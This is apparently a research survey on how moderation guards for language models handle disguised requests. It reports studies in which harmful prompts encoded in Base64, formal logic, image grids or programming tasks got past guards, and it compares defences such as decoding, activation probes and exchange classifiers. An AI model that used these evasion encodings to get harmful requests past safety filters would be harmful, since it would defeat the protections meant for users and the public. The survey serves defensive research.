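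Decoding can have only a small effect on real text. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) ran OpenAI's moderation model on 18,373 English, Korean and Vietnamese sentences, both as users wrote them and in standard form. Standardizing the text changed the verdict for 385 sentences (2.1%) and raised the share flagged from 7.02% to 7.63%, which implies that the model newly flagged about 250 sentences and stopped flagging about 140. Most of these users were probably writing informally, not trying to evade a filter.

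Rules can also decode standard formats, as Yang and colleagues' decoding layer did for Llama Guard. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) searches prompts for Base64, decodes it and marks the result with a prefix. The prefix may help the system's small classifier recognise disguised prompts, but it could also make the classifier more likely to flag a programmer's harmless Base64.

Translation works similarly but requires a model. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that in 13 of 16 languages, translating texts before classifying them worked better than using classifiers trained on different data. Translation helped more when its quality was good. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can add or hide toxic content.

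The table compares what the two kinds of decoder can reach.

| Disguise | Fixed rules | Restatement by a capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike or invisible characters | Yes, if the rules list them | Usually |
| Base64 or a Caesar cipher | Yes, if developers expected the code | Only if the model can decode it |
| Slang or a code word | Only from an up-to-date list | If the model knows the term or can guess it |
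| Euphemism | No | Sometimes, given enough context |
| Text in an image | Only after text recognition | Yes, if the model reads images |

Wan and colleagues' star-rating test suggests that decoding can help small models with learned conventions. However, the researchers supplied the meanings, which a real system would have to find itself.

### Eleven encodings, counted together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested decoding on two vision-language models, which accept images as well as text: Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and InternVL3 with 8 billion. Each model acted as its own decoder and was told not to answer the request. It transcribed any image, then restated the request in one or two sentences. They paired each model with five guards in turn: WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, ThinkGuard and GuardReasoner-VL. Of these guards, only GuardReasoner-VL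 can read images.

The researchers put 100 harmful requests from a public collection into eleven encodings. Five are text: set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 and a programming task. Six are images, such as faint writing or a grid that scatters parts of the request among harmless items. For comparison, the researchers used 300 harmless requests on borderline subjects, each as plain text and as a plain image. They did not put these through all eleven encodings, so the false-positive rates for most encodings are unknown.

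A request counted as broken if at least one of the eleven encodings got a harmful answer. With the best single guard and no decoding, an encoding succeeded on average for 17% of the requests to Qwen2.5-VL and about 20% of those to InternVL3. But 66% and 82% of the requests, respectively, were broken, because different encodings worked for different requests. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share of broken requests would have been near 17% if all eleven encodings had worked for the same requests, and about 89% if their successes had been unrelated.

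The any-encoding figure applies to a user who can try all eleven encodings or knows which one will work. It overstates the risk from someone who tries only once, or on a service that suspends accounts after several blocked requests.

The any-encoding figure also magnifies the judge's mistakes, because one false "harmful" among eleven replies is enough to count a request as broken. On 100 replies that people had also labelled, the judge, GPT-5-mini, wrongly called about 2 of 38 safe replies harmful and missed about 14 of 62 harmful ones. A second judge gave any-encoding figures up to 14 points higher on Qwen2.5-VL, but it ranked the three set-ups (guard alone, decoding, and judging both versions) in the same order for every guard. The comparisons between set-ups are therefore more reliable than the figures themselves.

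### Seeing the text and understanding it

When the request was in an image, the text-only guards usually received only a harmless placeholder. WildGuard therefore blocked none of the requests in five of the six image formats. This is a different problem from receiving coded text and failing to interpret it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave moderation models the raw transcript of each image, a paraphrase that didn't decode the request, or a restatement that did. Without any of these, WildGuard blocked 9% of harmful images and 0% of harmless ones. With the transcript, it blocked 92% of harmful images and 69% of harmless ones; with the paraphrase, 42% and 46%; and with the decoded restatement, 69% and 48%.

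The table shows the changes in block rate for Qwen2.5-VL, in percentage points. The last column compares the decoded restatement with the paraphrase.

| Guard | Harmful images, from transcribing | Harmless images, from transcribing | Harmful images, from decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | +84 | +69 | +27 |
| Qwen3Guard | +80 | +70 | +26 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +70 | +9 | +27 |
| ThinkGuard | +69 | +26 | +27 |
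| GuardReasoner-VL | +17 | +28 | +25 |

Transcription helped the four text-only guards far more than GuardReasoner-VL, as one would expect if they had simply been unable to see the request. It also made the guards block more harmless requests, with an increase of 9 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 69 for WildGuard. The researchers describe Llama Guard 3 as the laxer guard, but it was also better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Working from the transcripts, it blocked about 80% of the harmful images and 9% of the harmless ones, compared with 92% and 69% for WildGuard.

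Decoding helped all five guards by nearly the same amount, and the researchers attribute the gain to comprehension. However, four of the six image formats showed the whole request in ordinary English, so those formats left little to decode. The restatements also kept more of the original content words than the paraphrases did (40% versus 25%), which may account for much of the difference. The transcripts kept 80% of those words and produced the highest block rates.

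The text encodings are a better test of understanding, because the guard could already take them as input. The table shows WildGuard's block rates and how often Qwen2.5-VL's restatement still conveyed the original request, as judged by a language model that compared the two.

| Text encoding | Blocked without decoding | Blocked after decoding | Restatement kept the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 54% | 92% | 44% |
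| Formal logic | 29% | 83% | 18% |
| Classical Chinese | 20% | 46% | 27% |
| Base64 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Programming task | 28% | 27% | 4% |

Decoding clearly helped with set theory and formal logic. But WildGuard blocked far more of the formal logic requests than the decoder restated correctly, so it must often have reacted to a dangerous topic rather than the specific request. It might also flag harmless questions on the same topic. Qwen2.5-VL never recovered the meaning of the Base64 requests, so the 20 blocks there can't reflect that meaning, and they prevented little harm. The classical Chinese figures are less reliable, because the model that prepared the encodings refused to translate 26 of the 100 requests.

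For text, this gain did not raise refusals of plainly worded harmless requests. With WildGuard, refusals fell from 79% to 68%, apparently because the restatements softened alarming wording. The extra refusals came from images, where refusals rose from 17% to 57%. In an early run, the researchers had mistakenly left the harmless requests in the text field next to the images, so the guards could read them without a transcript. Decoding then lowered refusals for most of the guards, which fits this explanation.

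### Requests that disappear in the restatement

Decoding failed on the programming task. The guards blocked 97.4% of the harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% of the same requests wrapped in code. One restatement described the function the user wanted completed but reduced the hidden request to "a main task". That left nothing harmful for the guard to block, so the generator received the original version and rebuilt the request while completing the code.

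Decoding weakened Llama Guard 3 the most. With Qwen2.5-VL, it blocked 94% of the wrapped requests before decoding and 21% afterwards, and the share that got a harmful answer rose from 2% to 49%. This raised the any-encoding figure from 66% to 78%, so the system was less safe with decoding.

Part of the signal that Llama Guard 3 lost through decoding was a reaction to the wrapping. It flagged 10% of harmless requests in plain text and 61% when they were wrapped in code. The researchers had predicted that decoding would also destroy a useful signal for WildGuard, and an early version of the experiment seemed to confirm this. After they corrected an encoding error, decoding hardly changed WildGuard's block rate (28% to 27%), and they withdrew the explanation for WildGuard.

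Lee and colleagues define judging a disguised message and restoring it to plain wording as separate tasks for Korean text. A system that judges only the restored version can misclassify a message that the moderation model would have classified correctly in its original form.

### Judging both versions

To fix this, *Blind, Not Weak* has the guard also judge the undecoded text, which is the user's words plus any transcript. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL. "Broken" is the share of harmful requests that succeeded in at least one encoding, and "refused" is the share of harmless requests that the guard blocked or the generator refused.

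| Guard | Broken: guard alone | Broken: decoded | Broken: both judged | Refused: guard alone | Refused: decoded | Refused: both judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 48% | 62% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% | 49% | 62% | 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 65% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% | 44% | 47% | 62% |

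Without any guard, 89% of the harmful requests succeeded and the generator refused 26% of the harmless ones.

In all ten pairings of a guard with a model, fewer attacks succeeded when the guard judged both the transcript and the restatement than with decoding alone, because the two versions fail on different encodings. The restatement exposes a request written as logic, while the transcript preserves one scattered across a grid. WildGuard blocked 0% of grid requests without help, 29% after decoding and 84% when it judged both versions. Judging both also led to more refusals of harmless requests in every pairing, because a false alarm on either version is enough to block a request.

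The high refusal rates would not apply to ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests were borderline. InternVL3 refused 60% of them even without a guard.

This comparison depends heavily on the programming task. With all eleven encodings, decoding alone produced no improvement that was significant after correction for multiple tests, while judging both produced significant improvements in eight of ten pairings. Without the programming task, decoding alone produced significant improvements in nine pairings and judging both in two. Decoding alone might be enough for an operator whose generator never receives messages wrapped in this kind of task.

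None of the 30 configurations brought any-encoding success to 40% or below while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless requests. The refusal limit made no difference, because none reached 40% at any level of refusals. The researchers say this result describes the configurations they sampled and does not limit what such defences can achieve. They also had not set the 40% limit in advance. If both limits had been 50%, Llama Guard 3 with both versions judged would have passed, with 49% any-encoding success and 36% of harmless requests refused.

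The researchers got the attack success rate below 40% by adding SemanticSmooth, an existing defence that paraphrases the prompt several times and takes a majority vote among the answers. It stops most of the code-wrapped requests, which decoding handles worst. The combination cut the success rate to 30% but refused 84% of harmless requests, and the researchers tried it with only one guard and one model. All five guards checked only the input, so an output guard might have stopped some of the remaining harmful answers.

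### Larger decoders, repeats and cost

A weak decoder might explain the poor restatements, so the researchers had Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters do the restating. They tested it on nine encodings, leaving out the programming task. When GuardReasoner-VL judged both the original message and the restatement, success fell from 25% to 5% on image requests but rose from 14% to 25% on text requests. The overall change was not significant for either guard tested, and refusals rose by 3 or 4 points. The wording of the instruction had more effect than the size of the decoder. With one paraphrased instruction, success on the nine encodings fell from 45% to 28% when WildGuard judged only the restatement, while refusals rose from 64% to 79%.

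The researchers ran the experiment three times, and each any-encoding figure varied by at most 10 points. They also repeated it on 100 new harmful requests, and judging both versions once again lowered success in all ten pairings. These repeats make a chance result unlikely, but they used the same models and encodings.

Decoding adds delay because each step waits for the one before. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) adds up the delays of a system with guards at both ends as

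total = input guard + generator + output guard + 2 × network delay

A decoder adds delay because it must write a transcript and a restatement before the input guard can start. Writing text takes longer than giving a verdict. For example, *RealGuard*, with 8 billion parameters, took 57 milliseconds per check, while a guard of the same size that writes out its reasoning took 792 milliseconds.

In *Blind, Not Weak*, decoding required 2.21 times as many generator calls and took 1.89 times as long overall as a guard alone. Judging both versions took 2.20 times as long as the guard alone. The overhead could be higher for ordinary traffic, because a blocked request saves the call that would have answered it, and most ordinary requests aren't blocked. Each harmless text message would need two calls and each harmless image three.

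Yang and colleagues' fixed rules, by contrast, made a guard check take 11% longer. An operator could apply such rules to every message and send a large decoder only the text that still looks unusual. Most messages would then avoid the decoder's delay, but, as in other cascades, codes that look like ordinary words would never reach the decoder.

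## Larger guards, shared representations and updated vocabularies

Decoding each message before checking it roughly doubles the running time and fails on codes the decoder can't read. Developers can instead use a larger guard, read the generator's internal activations, judge the reply together with the prompt, teach the guard new terms, or send doubtful messages to human reviewers. The table sorts these remedies by the kind of failure they address.

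| Remedy | Helps with decoding failures? | Helps with decision failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger guard | Yes, if a larger model can read the code | Sometimes |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Perhaps, for ciphers | Not on standard tests |
| Reading the generator's activations | Yes, if the generator understands the code | Only if the generator represents the content as harmful |
| Judging the reply with the prompt | Yes, if one of them makes the other clear | Sometimes, because a reply can make the harm explicit |
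| Glossary or retrieval | Yes, for terms on the list | No |
| Retraining on new examples | Yes, for codes similar to the examples | Yes |
| New written policy | No | Yes, if the old rule caused the error |
| Refusing unreadable text | No | No |
| Human review | If the reviewer knows the code | If the reviewer knows the context |

Refusing unreadable text can still stop a harmful message, but the filter doesn't learn what the message means or get better at judging it.

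### Larger guards and guards that reason

Most comparisons of published guards mix the effect of size with differences in training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) separates the two better. The Anthropic researchers trained filters from five sizes of one Claude model series on the same amount of data, to catch attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons. At the same false-positive rate, larger filters caught more of these attempts. Among filters that checked prompts, larger ones also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of attempt. Only some of the attempts used ciphers or translation, so the result isn't specific to codes.

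The advantage of the largest models may not justify their price for everyday moderation. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark of moderation under changing rules, found that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were near the top, but that some mid-sized models were competitive and cost much less.

A guard can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether this helps by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways on 127,465 examples, once to write its reasoning and then a verdict, and once to give only the verdict. The average F1 scores, out of 100, were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When the guard wrote new reasoning for the same inputs, only about 5% of the verdicts changed, so most were apparently fixed before it began to write.

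LeanGuard, Na's 395-million-parameter classifier that writes nothing, scored 82.90. This was slightly better than two published reasoning guards with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. Na puts its computing cost at about a hundredth of theirs, using the estimate

cost ratio ≈ (T + 1) × (size of the reasoning guard / size of the classifier)

where T is the number of tokens of reasoning. The formula assumes that the guard processes the whole prompt again for every token it writes. Most systems store their earlier calculations and avoid this, so the real saving in computation is probably much smaller. The reasoning guard would still be slower, because it has to write one token at a time.

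Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help much, and coded text could be a harder test. Na also cites evidence that step-by-step reasoning brings large gains almost only in mathematics and symbolic tasks, which include decoding a Caesar cipher but not interpreting a euphemism. Two earlier results fit this pattern. OpenAI's o3 flagged nearly all the code-wrapped prompts that Xin and colleagues tested, though perhaps because of how they looked, while reasoning made GPT-4o worse at recognising disguised Chinese insults. If reasoning helps mainly with ciphers, a developer could often get the same benefit more cheaply from ordinary decoding software.

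Reasoning can't make up for poor perception either. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that an image-and-text guard that output only a label matched a reasoning guard on a benchmark of replies. Its analysis suggests that the image encoder limited both guards.

### Cascades for doubtful cases

A cascade reduces the computation a large guard needs by giving it only part of the traffic. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that TikTok runs on newly published videos. A lightweight router compares each video with a bank of known high-risk examples and sends only those that resemble one to a language model with 7 billion parameters and an image encoder, which judges them. The router filtered out 97.5% of the traffic, and the cascade used 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on everything. In a live trial on 12 kinds of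 violation, automatic moderation actions rose by 41% and precision improved by 19%.

This gain depended on fine-tuning, not size alone. Before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the large model on TikTok's own data, its maximum F1 was 31.3 out of 100, below the 36.8 of an older type of video classifier. Fine-tuning raised the large model's score to 61.3.

These scores also leave out the videos most relevant to coded language. All 50,000 test videos had already passed the router, so the test doesn't measure how many violations the router discarded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may miss some. If a coded video resembles nothing in the bank, the large model never receives it. But moderators can add an example to the bank without retraining anything, so they can respond quickly once someone notices a new code.

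A cascade can save much less when its first stage has to escalate everything it is unsure about. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) paired a 147-million-parameter classifier with an 8-billion-parameter guard. The cascade's F1 for prompts was 77.4 when the classifier escalated 43% of them and 81.1 when it escalated 62%. TikTok's router could discard far more, partly because most ordinary videos break no rule, whereas a test set usually contains many harmful items.

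Uncertainty is also a poor signal for when to escalate some coded language. A small guard that interprets "accountant" literally will give a confident verdict, so it won't escalate the caption. Reasoning guards' scores may be especially poor measures of uncertainty. Na found that a reasoning guard's scores clustered near the two extremes, and that it caught far fewer harmful items than LeanGuard under a strict limit on false positives.

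### Reading the generator's own activations

A developer can also train a detector on the activations the generator already computes. Because the detector uses the generator's understanding of the message, it can be very small and still cover codes that a separate small guard couldn't decode. The theorem by Ball and colleagues doesn't rule out this design, because it assumes that the filter can't inspect the generator's internal calculations.

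*Legilimens* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early detector that uses the generator's own activations. It takes them from the last layer as the generator produces either the first token of a reply, when it has processed the whole prompt, or the last token, when it has processed the reply too. A small network then classifies the content. This adds 0.003 milliseconds per query, regardless of the text's length, while the separate moderation systems in the same test took between 30 and 802 milliseconds.

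Wu and colleagues tested the detector on five generators with 6 or 7 billion parameters. When the harmful prompts used encodings, simple encryption or split-up text, the detector missed 5% to 29% of the harmful exchanges, depending on the generator. With other disguises, such as role-play, it missed less than 4% for four of the five generators. The researchers suggest that the generators may not have understood the encoded prompts, in which case many of these misses would be harmless.

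The false-positive rate stayed at or below 2%, but the harmless half of the test contained only ordinary, undisguised instructions, so the test didn't measure whether the detector would wrongly flag a harmless message written in code.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, use more of the model. Their detector, SIREN, first trains a separate probe on each layer. A penalty during training pushes most of each probe's weights towards zero, and SIREN keeps only the activations with the largest remaining weights. It then scales each layer's selected activations according to how well that layer's probe performed, and a small network combines them into a verdict.

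The researchers compared SIREN with guards built from the same general models. The table gives the average F1 scores on seven standard benchmarks.

| General model | SIREN reading this model | Guard built from this model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, SIREN trains 14 million parameters, and Jiao and colleagues estimate that guards that write out a verdict need about four times as much computation. The benchmark comparison favours SIREN because it trained on examples from all seven benchmarks and could learn what each one counts as unsafe. But it also beat the guards on a benchmark of models' written reasoning that it hadn't trained on, by an average of about 11% for the 8-billion-parameter models.

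SIREN did almost as well with the smallest model as with the largest, but these benchmarks weren't designed to test codes. The difference would probably be larger on Base64, which small models often can't read. A detector attached to a smaller model can only use what that model understands, so an operator would have to attach SIREN to the generator itself to close the comprehension gap.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did.

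But a generator can understand a message without representing it as harmful, as Karne's experiment with indirect requests showed. Reading its activations could therefore replace a decoding failure with a decision failure, in which the message is understood but still not flagged. The method also requires access to the generator's internals, which an outside moderation company may not have. On a social platform, there is usually no generator to read.

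### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check both the prompt and the reply. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution, and a language model generates training examples from it. The developers then translate, paraphrase and otherwise disguise these examples so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms.

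To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, spending a total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

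An improved version, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested on chemical weapons, was much closer to usable. It blocked 95% of automated attempts of kinds absent from its training, compared with 14% for the generator alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part contributed, using a sample of prompts from the contest with the prototype. With only its own safety training, the generator gave a sufficiently detailed answer to about 14% of them. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it by about another three-quarters, to 0.5%.

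However, its output classifier received the reply without the prompt, so the reply could look harmless if the prompt had established substitute words. For the successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the Anthropic researchers replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the prompt. They then used a cascade to reduce computation, and finally made a probe on the generator's activations the first stage. The table shows the results, where a "serious weakness" is a method that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

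| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper reports less than half as many weaknesses per attempt for the exchange classifier as for the first system. This could easily be luck, because the testers found two weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, and the first system's rate would have produced about four. The three later systems all judge the exchange as a whole. Together they had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate, which is better evidence for judging the reply in context. The comparison still isn't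 exact, because the protected model, the test questions and the rewards changed between some of the rounds.

The last system also avoids much of the usual weakness of cascades. Its first stage is a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that has to understand the coded request, so a code that the model can understand is less likely to get past the probe. The probe sent about 5.5% of live exchanges to the larger classifier, and the final verdict combined both scores. In separate tests, the errors of the probe and a classifier were more independent than those of two classifiers, which explains why combining them helped.

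Coding a conversation can also make the model's answers less accurate, so a user who gets past the filter may get a wrong answer. Two disguises that affected both the request and the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%.

These are the best results for any of the remedies, but they concern a narrow set of forbidden subjects that ordinary users seldom raise. A filter for harassment or hate speech would receive many more borderline messages, so its refusal rate would probably be higher. Failure to find a complete bypass in a contest also doesn't prove that none exists. Experts working outside the reward programme found methods that worked across the questions against the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

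### Teaching the guard new terms

If a code word wasn't in a model's training data and the model can't infer its meaning from context, someone has to supply the meaning. A glossary does this directly, while a retrieval system looks up only the terms that appear in a message and adds their meanings to the guard's prompt.

Both work best for expressions that have no ordinary meaning, such as "seggs". An entry for "grape" or "mascara" gives the guard a possible coded meaning, but the guard must still determine whether the writer is discussing fruit or make-up. If the guard treats every listed word as a warning sign, each new entry of this kind will add false positives.

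A guard that accepts written policies can receive new definitions and rules without retraining. *CoPE* (2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that applies whatever content policy a developer gives it and responds in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Changing the policy can fix a decision failure caused by a bad rule. It can also help with decoding if the developer adds the meanings of new terms, in which case the policy serves as a glossary.

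Retraining takes longer but can teach a classifier patterns that a list can't contain, such as the implicit toxicity that Wen and colleagues' small classifier learned to catch. Sharma and colleagues found that training on more data and more kinds of disguise generally made their classifiers more robust, including against kinds they had left out of training. A developer therefore doesn't need an example of every code, at least when new codes resemble old ones.

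The examples need correct labels, which are hard to assign when annotators don't know the slang. Na found that LeanGuard stayed accurate even when a large share of its training labels were wrong. But Na corrupted the labels at random. If annotators consistently label a new code word as harmless, the guard will learn the same mistake.

There seems to be no good measurement of how fast such vocabularies go out of date. Chance and Chang argue that youth slang and platform-specific terms can change faster than moderation systems, but they don't estimate the speed. TikTok creators described a move from "s3x" to "seggs", which suggests that updating a filter can itself make a glossary obsolete. GPT-4's success in 2024 with terms from 2022 shows only that a model can catch up with older codes.

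An invented example shows why the replacement rate matters. Suppose a glossary covers every code in use today, and new codes replace 5% of those in use each month. Without updates, the glossary would cover 54% of the codes in use a year later. A full update every three months would keep coverage from falling below about 86%. If the monthly rate were 20%, coverage would fall to 51% within three months. Researchers could measure the real rate by freezing a guard and its glossary, then testing them each month on newly collected posts.

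### Reclaimed slurs

Even a complete and current glossary would not settle every moderation decision. In Chance and Chang's audit of three reclaimed slurs, the meanings of the words were widely known, but the systems still had to judge how the writer was using them. The audit covered GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's older Perspective system, as well as the guards and their general counterparts.

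No system reliably agreed with the annotators from the targeted communities. Across the three slurs, agreement ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. It was highest for a slur against women and lowest for one against Black people, for which nearly every system did worse than chance. Llama Guard 3 assigned posts that reclaimed a slur to largely the same hazard categories as derogatory posts.

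Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. F1 rose for GPT-4o, OpenAI's service and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's service, both with the definitions, did better. The models' explanations repeated words from the definitions, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", and some of these words appeared in explanations of both verdicts. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than how they made them.

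The F1 scores can be misleading because reclaimed use counted as the positive class. A model that always answered "reclaimed" would have scored about 0.74, so a rise in F1 may only mean that a model gave this answer more often. Gemma 2's results are better evidence that the definitions helped, because for all three slurs, most of the verdicts it changed after receiving them became correct.

When the systems made these errors, they often lacked information about the speaker, which neither a larger guard nor a detector that reads activations could reliably get from the text alone. The errors aren't decoding failures in the usual sense, since the systems had the words and, with the longer prompt, the definitions.

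### Refusing or escalating what the filter can't judge

A filter can refuse a message it can't read, without deciding whether the content is harmful. Sharma and colleagues similarly trained their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication or ask for answers that nobody could understand without the prompt. An honest chatbot user can usually rephrase a refused request in plain words. On a social platform, a similar rule might also remove private jokes, data that programmers share and posts in languages the filter doesn't know. It would miss euphemisms and code words, because they look readable.

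A filter that flags messages readily can flag far more harmless messages than harmful ones, because harmful messages are usually rare. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 900 harmful messages and 49,950 harmless ones.

| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
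| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 |
| Passed | 100 | 949,050 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flags, or 1.8%, are correct. A filter that could read every code and caught all 1,000 harmful messages would raise this only to 2.0% if it still flagged 5% of the harmless ones. For half of the flags to be correct at a 90% detection rate, the filter could flag no more than 0.09% of harmless messages.

Suppose a second filter with the same error rates checks everything the first one flagged, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. About 24% of the messages flagged by both would then be harmful, but the two filters together would catch only 81% of the harmful messages. The second filter would probably repeat some of the first one's errors, because many filters react to the same alarming words. Xin and colleagues list harmless requests that were wrongly flagged, including one for a poem about the Holocaust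 and another about the history of bomb technology.

People could review the flags instead. At 30 seconds each, 50,850 flags would take about 424 hours. Even with perfect reviewers, this would be worthwhile only if missing one harmful message is worse than doing about 57 reviews. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) formalises this choice by training a predictor to recognise when a language model's moderation verdict is unreliable, then weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of a human review. Such a predictor could save a lot of work, but it has to detect errors the model makes confidently, including literal readings of coded words.

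Reviewers also need to know the language of the people they moderate. Professional moderators did poorly in Mehta and Giunchiglia's test of children's slang, so escalating such messages to ordinary staff could raise costs without doing much to clarify what the messages mean.

Chance and Chang recommend human review for categories that depend on the speaker's identity and want the affected communities to help write the rules, but tested neither proposal. Their annotators had relevant experience and still disagreed about some posts, so a platform that asks community members to decide would need a rule for settling disagreements.
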